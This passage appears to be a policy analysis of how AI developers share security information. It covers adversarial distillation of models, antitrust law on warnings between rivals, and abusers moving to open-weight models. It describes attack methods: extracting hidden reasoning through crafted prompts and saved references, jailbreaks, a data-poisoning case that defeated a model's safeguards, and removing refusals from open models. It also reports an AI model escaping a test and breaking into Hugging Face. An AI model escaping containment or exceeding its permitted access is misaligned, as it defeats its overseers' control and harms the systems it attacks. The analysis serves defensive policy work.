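Security specialists consider better sharing important, but they consider some other improvements more cost-effective. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, then refined the results at a workshop. The participants ranked possible projects by importance and cost-effectiveness. "Information and incident sharing" came second for importance, after a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness, behind projects such as a public library of security tools and a set of plans for responding to incidents.

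The difference between the two ranks makes sense, because one organization can build a library alone, while an exchange is of little use until several competitors agree on terms and start contributing. The project the experts ranked was also broader than the Forum's agreement, since it included incident reports and connected AI companies with other industries and the government.

The ranking shows what a small, selected group expected to be useful, not the results of any existing exchange. Three authors also had a financial interest in the wider list, because they work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and standards for such testing came second for cost-effectiveness. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias, and Gekker and colleagues disclosed the conflict. They did not include information sharing among the recommendations they identified as good for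 Irregular's business, so the conflict probably had little effect on that recommendation's rank.

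## Joint action against the copying of AI models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cooperated more visibly against companies that copy their models than against scammers or hackers who use them. The copiers use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of a rival's model. A copier gets a capable model without paying for most of the research, and can then sell it for less than the original.

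### How distillation works

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and gives each possible next piece a probability. In distillation, a developer puts a question to a strong "teacher" model, then adjusts a weaker "student" model so that it is more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same question. A company that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60 percent, another 30 and a third 10, the student learns from all three probabilities in a single example. An outsider sees only the word the teacher produced, so its student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

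Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also counts training on an open model as authorized if the license permits it. The distillation the Forum calls adversarial is often covert and often breaks the developer's terms of use.

The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Developers usually hide the full version from customers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks and found that those given exact reasoning did better than those given summaries.

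Someone copying a model can ask for its reasoning directly, ask it to improve somebody else's reasoning, or have it grade answers and explain the marks. The Forum notes that all these requests also have innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect. Anthropic published a typical prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give fully reasoned conclusions. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

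Many copiers also open accounts under false names or pay with stolen cards, which would get any customer banned. A rule against training on a model's outputs is different because it restricts what customers may do with answers they have paid for.

### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

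Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and server details. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity fit its published product plans, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

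The links to individual staff and product plans are stronger evidence than a network address, because several copiers may use the same proxy. Anthropic later found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. But it didn't publish the records behind its accusations, so outsiders can't check whether the accusations are correct.

Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment, and TechInformed found no public response either. The Chinese government responded in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its new Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the ministry flatly denied that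 Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Even if it is, that doesn't address the charge that the companies used fake accounts to do it.

### What the rivals shared

On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun working together to detect distillation that broke their terms. People familiar with the matter said the companies exchanged information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose 2025 agreement already covered attempts to manipulate a model. Uncertainty over antitrust law limited what they shared. Two months later, Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, was still asking Congress for antitrust guidance.

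In February Anthropic was already sending technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and other companies' observations had helped it identify some of the copiers. Bloomberg was therefore probably describing a more organized form of sharing that had already begun.

Early warnings could help because copiers test their methods before using them at scale. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful methods in a larger campaign. If Anthropic's rivals learned of those methods in time, they could test them on their own models and block any that worked.

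Similar attacks reach more than one developer. Claude gives customers a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract hidden reasoning. In that attempt, the operators also manipulated the model instead of breaking any encryption.

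### Copying after April

In September 2026 Anthropic reported new campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table compares its counts with those from February, which came without dates.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
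| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Copying may have grown less than that, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Some of the traffic also came from the copiers' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. But Alibaba's campaign alone peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the sharing that Bloomberg reported in April had not stopped large-scale copying by the summer.

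Banning accounts had limited effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A shared list of banned customers would do little to stop that trade unless it also included the resellers who record the conversations.

The US government took up the developers' complaint. In an April memo, reported in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described coordinated copying through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax,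 StepFun and Z.ai and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. The agencies urged developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, since copiers deliberately spread their requests across many services. This encouragement may make companies less nervous about sharing, but it doesn't change antitrust law.

The advisory contains some doubtful details. According to the agencies, DeepSeek had copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's parameters under a permissive license, so training on its outputs looks like what the Forum calls authorized distillation.

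### Evidence of a fall

The first sign that copying had become less productive came in October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99 percent. The company was counting pieces of extracted reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so the harvest of ordinary answers may have fallen less. In November OpenAI reported that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning had succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement, but an internal test can't measure how much copying actually took place.

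Both companies credited changes to their own systems. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei explains that OpenAI's system now discards hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, which blocks one way of tricking the model into revealing that reasoning. Anthropic introduced a similar restriction for new customers who connect their own software to Claude. Warnings from rivals may have helped the companies choose these defenses, but each company could adopt them on its own.

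Measures against copying also harm some honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false positive rate of Anthropic's detection software below 0.1 percent. At a rate just under that, 10 million legitimate requests could still produce nearly 10,000 false positives, and Anthropic may charge for a request it has blocked. O’Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong.

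The federal agencies also recommended giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers. This could hurt an innocent customer more than a refusal would, because the customer may rely on the slightly worse answers without realizing that anything is wrong. An email sender whose mail bounces at least knows there is a problem.

### Who loses when a model is copied

Developers have an unusually strong reason to warn one another about copying. Suppose three developers would each lose $10 million in sales if a copier released a cheap competing model. One of them catches the copier and bans it, but the copier still has an 80 percent chance of getting what it needs from the other two. Warning them would cost the first developer $1 million in staff time and legal review, and would lower that chance to 60 percent. Its expected loss would fall from $8 million to $6 million, so it would save $1 million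 after the cost of the warning, even if it never received one in return.

Now suppose the banned customer is a scammer who moves to another developer and takes $10 million from pensioners. The first developer loses nothing, but a warning would still cost it $1 million. It might send one out of conscience or fear of bad publicity or new laws, but not to protect its own sales.

Zhipu's behavior fits the first case. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff turned instead to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic would have to compete with the resulting model no matter where Zhipu got its training data, so it had a commercial reason to want the other American company's model better defended.

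Copying also harms people other than the developers. Proxy services use stolen cards and other companies' API keys, and Moonshot and DeepSeek exposed their customers' confidential data to Anthropic, probably without telling the customers. The public is also at risk, because a copied model may be able to help with a cyberattack but lack the original's safeguards. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the national security case for government and industry action in a June paper (CNAS (2026)). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the industry's own defenses are necessary but not sufficient.

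How much capability the copiers gain is uncertain and, according to Just Security, which publishes legal and policy analysis, difficult to measure from outside. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that many people, including the researcher Braden Hancock, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's advanced abilities. The developers may sincerely believe that copying endangers the public, but the threat to their sales would be reason enough to cooperate.

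AI developers sometimes share warnings when the victims are outsiders, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan political posts. Anthropic told other developers about a Chinese app studio whose fake dating profiles had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It also warned them about a service that gave virologists covert access to Claude and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. These cases show that protecting revenue isn't developers' only reason to share. But they were individual warnings, and Anthropic's went to companies whose models the abusers were already using. The joint effort against copying is therefore weak evidence that rivals would set up a regular exchange about fraud or harassment.

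### Self-defense or exclusion?

The companies accused of copying also compete with the developers accusing them. The developers say they are defending themselves against customers who lied to get access and then broke the terms. Each developer would block such a customer whatever its rivals did, which suggests independent decisions more than a group boycott. Bloomberg described developers sharing information to detect copiers but did not report an agreement about whom to serve.

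China's commerce ministry sees the US claims about distillation as an attempt to suppress competition. On this view, established developers are using their terms of service to keep out cheaper rivals. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

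The ministry has a point about the terms, since a rule that forbids customers to train a competing model protects the seller from competition, even if it also serves other purposes. SiliconANGLE reported that many people also found Anthropic's complaint ironic because the company had trained its own models on huge amounts of copyrighted material. And Chinese labs can't legitimately buy access from Anthropic, which refuses on national security grounds to sell to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries.

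Harris Interactive made a similar complaint in 2000, when it said AOL had blocked its survey mail to favor a market research company that AOL owned. In both disputes, the company accused of abuse competed with a business that could gain from cutting it off. But Harris sent its mail under its own name and said it had records of when each recipient had signed up, so the argument was largely about what counted as consent. The Chinese labs, if Anthropic is right, used thousands of false identities. A company that openly bought access and then trained a model on the answers would be much closer to Harris's position.

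An innocent company could also look like a copier. Suppose a small American firm uses Claude to grade the answers of its own customer service model. Like a copier, it sends huge numbers of repetitive requests on a narrow subject. If Anthropic reported the firm, and OpenAI and Google banned it without checking their own records, the firm would lose three major suppliers because of one report from a possible future competitor.

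Microsoft decided for itself to deliver Harris's surveys despite the MAPS listing. The AI developers can make a good case for self-defense if they too investigate each warning and decide for themselves. They would find it much harder to defend an agreement to ban every company that one of them accuses, or to put the same restriction on training into all their terms.

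## Antitrust law and the expiring US protection for sharing

US law already protects some of what AI developers might tell one another about attackers. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies issued a policy statement supporting the sharing of cyber threat information, and in 2015 Congress exempted much of that sharing from antitrust law. Both measures predate modern chatbots, so it is unclear how far they protect a warning about a jailbreak or a banned customer. The exemption is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

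### What the antitrust agencies said in 2014

Some companies had been withholding threat information from competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, issued on April 10, 2014, that antitrust law was not and should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing.

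They meant incident reports, alerts and technical data such as file hashes, malicious web addresses and the email addresses that attackers use. They would judge an exchange under the rule of reason, by asking why companies share the information, what it consists of and whether sharing it is likely to harm competition. Threat data raises little concern on any of these questions. Companies almost always share it to protect their networks, and knowing where an attack comes from doesn't help anyone raise prices.

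The agencies' main precedent was a letter the Justice Department had sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute. This nonprofit wanted energy companies to exchange security practices, vulnerabilities and eventually live data about attacks. The department had no objection as long as the companies shared only security information and didn't discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. Energy companies can easily avoid discussing future products, but an AI developer may not be able to when it warns rivals about an unreleased model.

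The statement offers companies limited reassurance. In it, two agencies explain how they intend to use their own powers, and they added that the analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that private plaintiffs can still sue regardless of the agencies' guidance, and that enforcement priorities change. The statement also does not reduce a company's liability under privacy laws, as Braverman (2014) noted the day after it came out. But it is still in effect. When the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024, they said the withdrawal did not affect the statement, according to comments filed by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group.

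### What the 2015 Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. Besides addresses and hashes, indicators include information needed to describe a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, suspicious probing of a network, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is something a company uses to detect or stop a threat, such as a filtering rule.

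The antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange this information or help one another prevent, investigate or limit a threat. The exchange has to help protect an information system or the data on it. The Act states that it doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition.

Another provision bars lawsuits against companies for sharing that follows the Act's rules, such as the requirement to first remove personal information that the company knows is not directly related to the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that shared information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements, so a competitor can't obtain it with a public records request. The government can't use it against the company in regulatory proceedings either, according to CNAS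 (2026). Protection is strongest for companies that send information to the government through the Department of Homeland Security, which runs a system for exchanging indicators automatically.

Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat data. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He would still like Congress to update them, for example by mentioning distillation attacks.

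### Four things a developer might share

The table applies the two texts to four kinds of information. The doubtful entries follow from their wording, not from court rulings.

| Information | 2014 statement | 2015 Act, while in force |
|---|---|---|
| The network address of a machine attacking the developer | Clearly covered | Clearly covered |
| A jailbreak | Probably acceptable | Covered or doubtful, depending on the safeguard |
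| The identity of a banned fraudster | Doubtful | Doubtful for a hacker, probably outside for a scammer |
| A plan to delay a release | Outside | Outside |

In 2014, the agencies gave an attacker's address as an example of a threat indicator, because a company that knows where a flood of junk traffic comes from can block it. The address of the criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days would also qualify. But an address doesn't qualify merely because its user broke a developer's rules, for example by asking a chatbot for scam letters, since that isn't an attack on a computer system.

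Whether the Act covers a jailbreak depends largely on what the safeguard protects. A jailbreak that makes an AI assistant hand over a company's private files fits the Act well, because it defeats a control that protects data on a computer system. It is harder to apply the Act to a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. That safeguard protects people outside the system, and the attacker has neither taken data nor stopped the model from running. A developer could argue that manipulating a model damages the integrity of the system, but a court might disagree. Under the Act, merely violating a consumer service's terms is not a cybersecurity threat.

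The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that the 2014 statement fits jailbreaks poorly too, since it concentrates on things like addresses and threat signatures. The statement's examples are of that kind, but the reasoning behind them also applies to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is technical information that reveals nothing about prices and lets the recipient repair its own model. The antitrust risk is therefore small even without an exemption, unless the warning also discloses details of an unreleased product.

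It is harder to say whether the Act protects sharing a fraudster's identity. If he used a chatbot only to write to his victims, the Act probably doesn't apply, because he didn't threaten a computer system. If he also stole API keys, a developer could share a description of the theft and might be able to include his name, because it relates directly to the threat. A regular exchange of such names would start to resemble the customer lists that the Act leaves unprotected. The closest support for such an exchange is the FTC staff's advice on the money-transfer companies' database, which the 2014 statement cites in a footnote.

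Telling a rival about a banned customer differs from agreeing with the rival to refuse him. In 1998 the Justice Department approved an exchange of information about the Year 2000 computer problem, but said it would be concerned if companies used the exchange to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. An agreement to ban a customer would invite the kind of group boycott claims that mailers brought against the first blocklist.

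Agreements to delay a release raise the most serious problem. Suppose two developers each discover that their next model can write working attacks on common software, and both want to give software makers 60 days to fix the flaws those attacks exploit. The Act allows them to share information about the flaws. But if they also agree that neither will release its model for 60 days, they have restricted output, which courts ordinarily condemn without weighing the reasons.

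Felstead examines Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal for coordinated pauses and finds that the antitrust risk depends on how the companies come to pause. A developer that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, has not made an agreement. A contract to pause together would carry considerable risk. In another version, each developer promises an outside auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails a safety test. Felstead thinks this might still count as a restriction on output, but independent auditors and objective tests would help the companies argue that courts should judge it under the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

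Developers can face similar questions without agreeing on a date. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies early access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in software. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh warned that this coalition, Project Glasswing, risked violating the Sherman Act. Its purpose was defensive, but some participants compete with one another, and a company left out could complain that its rivals had received a powerful tool first.

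### Safe harbors and clearer guidance

Felstead wants Congress or the antitrust agencies to remove the uncertainty. His most direct proposal is an exemption for AI that copies the 2015 one. A bill the Law Reform Institute drafted in May 2025 would protect the exchange of information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". It would probably cover the jailbreak about the virus. It might also cover a warning about a scammer, depending on how broadly Congress defined the risk. The institute would let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow.

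Congress could also expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. That law has courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the government in advance limit their liability to actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks the law would already cover many joint safety tests. It doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so he suggests an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

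The agencies could act without Congress by publishing new guidelines with a safe harbor, a description of conduct they will not challenge. The guidelines they withdrew in 2024 had safe harbors for companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and for joint research that faced at least three comparable rival efforts. As Felstead admits, neither would probably help the leading AI developers, because there are so few of them.

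The agencies extended the deadline for comments on replacement guidelines from April 24 to May 21, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In its comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbor that would cover AI security and broader safety problems, such as models that produce false statements. The broader request is harder to justify because customers choose between models partly on accuracy, so developers that coordinated their work on it might compete less. The institute accepts some limits, quoting Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who would exclude agreements on price, output or customers and any exchange of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. The safe harbor would still not cover an agreed delay.

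A developer could also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to sue over a specific plan, as the Electric Power Research Institute did. The department can say yes, say no, or decline to say. Felstead writes that AI developers had not yet tried this, possibly because they feared that an inconclusive answer would leave them worse off. A favorable letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits or prevent the department from changing its mind. But it would take far less effort than a new statute, and it would address an actual exchange rather than AI cooperation in general.

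### Does existing law already allow enough?

The opposing view is that companies can already share narrow security information and need good procedures more than a new exemption. Felstead concedes much of this. He says it isn't clear that genuine safety cooperation would violate antitrust law, and that most of it would probably survive the rule of reason. Enforcers have limited staff and don't open an investigation merely because competitors work together. He cites no case against companies for sharing safety or security information. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have been sharing it, and three of them have also shared information about distillation.

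The opposing view is convincing for network addresses and most jailbreaks, but less so for information about people, where the law is less certain and the sender often has little to gain. If a warning has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a lawsuit that would cost $5 million, its expected cost is $5,000. That won't stop a developer from warning rivals about someone whose copying threatens its own sales, but it may be enough to stop a warning about a banned scammer. Legal protection therefore matters most for warnings that benefit other companies' customers, and the 2015 Act covers those warnings least clearly.

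Some experts report this kind of reluctance. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity on November 20, 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts it consulted considered uncertainty over liability a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. This is evidence that lawyers and executives worry about liability, but it doesn't show how many warnings they withheld.

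Another possible gap concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that information about such attacks is "not necessarily protected" by existing antitrust safe harbors. They describe a security researcher who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which later let people get around the model's safeguards.

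They don't set out the legal reasoning, but the concern is plausible. A warning about poisoned data can reveal where a developer gets its training material and how it filters it, which a competitor would like to know. The Act's wording also makes it unclear whether it covers all data poisoning. It clearly applies when an intruder breaks into a developer's servers and alters its data, but someone who posts text on a public website that the developer then collects has not broken into anything, even though the text may damage the model.

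Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to declare that information about these attacks isn't competitively sensitive. That would reassure companies less than Banerjee and Aarne suggest, because the department doesn't enforce antitrust law. A declaration from the Justice Department and the FTC would reassure them more, but only Congress could also protect them from private antitrust suits.

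### Two lapses and three short renewals

Congress passed the 2015 Act with a ten-year term. Since that term ended, Congress has renewed the Act three times, each for less than a year, and has let it lapse twice.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force for its original term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |
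| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

The dates of the lapses come from Bureaucracy Times, a blog that cites guidance from the government's cybersecurity agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the latest extension in September. During a lapse, companies may still share, but new exchanges don't get the Act's antitrust and liability protection. Companies can still rely on the 2014 statement, so passing on an attacker's address remains a low antitrust risk. Losing the Act's protection matters more for doubtful information and for lawsuits unrelated to antitrust. After the first lapse, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that the legal risk had grown, particularly for sharing among private companies.

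On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups, including the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, asked congressional negotiators to end the uncertainty by using the annual defense policy bill to renew the information sharing law for another ten years. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need to share information faster, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have also asked for a simple extension.

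The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He says he will support one only if it includes a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's dealings with platforms, under President Biden, over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The agency and the Act share the initials CISA, and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of conflating them.

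Government pressure on platforms is a legitimate concern, and Lantern's rules against direct government signals address a similar one. But Paul's provision, which would govern what officials may ask platforms to remove, is separate from the Act's rules on how companies share technical information about attacks. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress wants companies to share threat data. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills for a ten-year renewal, one of which would also have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved a third bill, which would make some changes to the Act.

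By November 23, 2026, Congress had not settled the matter. Roll Call suggested a decision might wait for the new Congress in January, when the committee could have a different chair.

### Did companies share less?

Lawyers expected the lapses to discourage sharing. In October 2025 Mayer Brown (2025) warned that sharing "may be chilled", and the Congressional Research Service later wrote that exchanges and technical help among companies might collapse without the Act. Daniel, who sees what members of his alliance share, told Roll Call a year after the original expiration that he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged other organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

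His account is the best direct evidence, but it covers companies that had already joined an exchange and had procedures in place, and these were the least likely to stop sharing. The lapses were also too short to reveal much, since one lasted six weeks and the other three days, mostly over a weekend. A company that already shares may carry on if it expects Congress to restore the law soon, but one that has never shared may wait for a lasting rule before it pays lawyers to draft an agreement.

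Even precise counts would be hard to interpret because the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, and Daniel attributed a fall in government alerts to reduced staff and money. A useful comparison would count the indicators companies sent one another each week before, during and after the lapses, excluding any that came from the government. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether established exchanges shrank a little or new ones failed to start.

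### The European position

The European Union takes a less direct approach. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to let companies voluntarily exchange information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities, but the companies must still follow competition and data protection law. The EU also has block exemptions, which approve whole categories of agreement in advance if they meet certain conditions. Felstead mentions the one for joint research as a possible model for AI safety work. The EU's AI Act reduces the need for some agreements between rivals, because it requires each developer of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and limit serious risks whether or not its competitors agree to do the same.

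### Government plans for an AI exchange

The US government has also proposed to organize sharing itself. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. Companies in many industries already exchange security information through an ISAC, and the one for banks and other financial firms is among the best known.

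Banerjee and Aarne object that this plan serves industries that use AI but leaves out the companies that develop it. They propose a center whose members would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the large cloud companies and agencies such as the NSA and FBI. The government would supply intelligence about particular attackers, and the companies would report incidents and new attack methods.

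An AI-ISAC would fill two gaps in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. It would include xAI, which is not in the Forum, and government agencies might be able to link an attack on one developer to a foreign operation that no company could identify alone. But some companies would be more cautious about sharing, because a regulator or prosecutor might learn about their mistakes. The 2015 Act partly addresses that concern by limiting how regulators can use shared information, but only while it is in force. An AI-ISAC would therefore be much easier to start after a long renewal of the Act than during another short-term extension.

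The government has more power over its own departments than over AI developers. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the cybersecurity agency to issue binding instructions to speed up the defense of federal systems. Days later, the agency gave other agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws. The agency can't order AI developers to warn one another in the same way. A 2022 law does require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government. But the detailed rule missed its October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. Reports under that law would go only to the government, while the 2015 Act lets companies inform one another directly.

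On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The declaration may make such alerts more normal, but it can't change how American antitrust law treats them.

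## Abusers who change provider or run open-weight models

Even if the law let AI developers share every warning, the people they ban could still go elsewhere. A fraudster who loses his ChatGPT account can try Claude, then a developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and finally a model on his own computer. Displacement, the movement of abusers to less defended services, is the main limit on any agreement among developers. How serious it is depends on how many abusers move and how much worse the alternatives are for their purposes.

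### Evidence that abusers move

The published case reports can't establish what share of AI abuse involves open-weight models. Most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve Claude or ChatGPT. The scammers in Cambodia who posed as a dating agency used ChatGPT, for example, and the Russian espionage group used Claude. But Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these reports, and each sees mainly its own service. Nobody keeps similar records of what people do with models on their own machines. There is even less evidence about abuse imagery. Lantern's signals about AI-made abuse material in 2025 were all web addresses, which don't reveal the model behind a site.

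A few abusers used more than one provider. Zhipu's staff and the covert service for virologists both turned to other models because of Claude's safeguards, not because of a ban. The Kenyan case is less clear, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the user came to Claude after OpenAI closed an account or had used both services all along.

No attacker in these cases lost an account and then downloaded an open-weight model. Some attackers probably do, but this is an inference. In one well-documented case, a victim switched to an open model. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used Zhipu's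 open GLM-5.2 instead.

Bans can reduce harm even if most abusers switch to another model. Suppose 100 abusers each do 10 units of harm with a leading model. If joint bans make 30 of them give up and the other 70 switch to a worse model, where they do 8 units each, total harm falls from 1,000 to 560. If the other model is just as good, total harm falls only to 700. Much older models are already good enough to write scam letters, so bans should accomplish more against people who need the newest abilities, such as building working attacks on well-defended software.

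### Why nobody can recall a published model

When Anthropic closes an account, the customer stops getting answers because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. A published model is a set of files that anyone with a copy can run on a machine with no internet access. Forkast puts the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1.4 terabytes, which takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. If Moonshot deleted the files from its page, every existing copy would still work.

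The developer's safeguards don't reliably come with a downloaded model. Software that screens requests stays on the developer's servers, and others can undo any training the model may have had to refuse some requests. The programmer jyn's September 2026 post, *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, describes how GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and cheaper model from Zhipu, refused on Zhipu's own service to explain how to build a pipe bomb. About a week after the model's release, a group called DealignAI was already offering a copy without the refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the full GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

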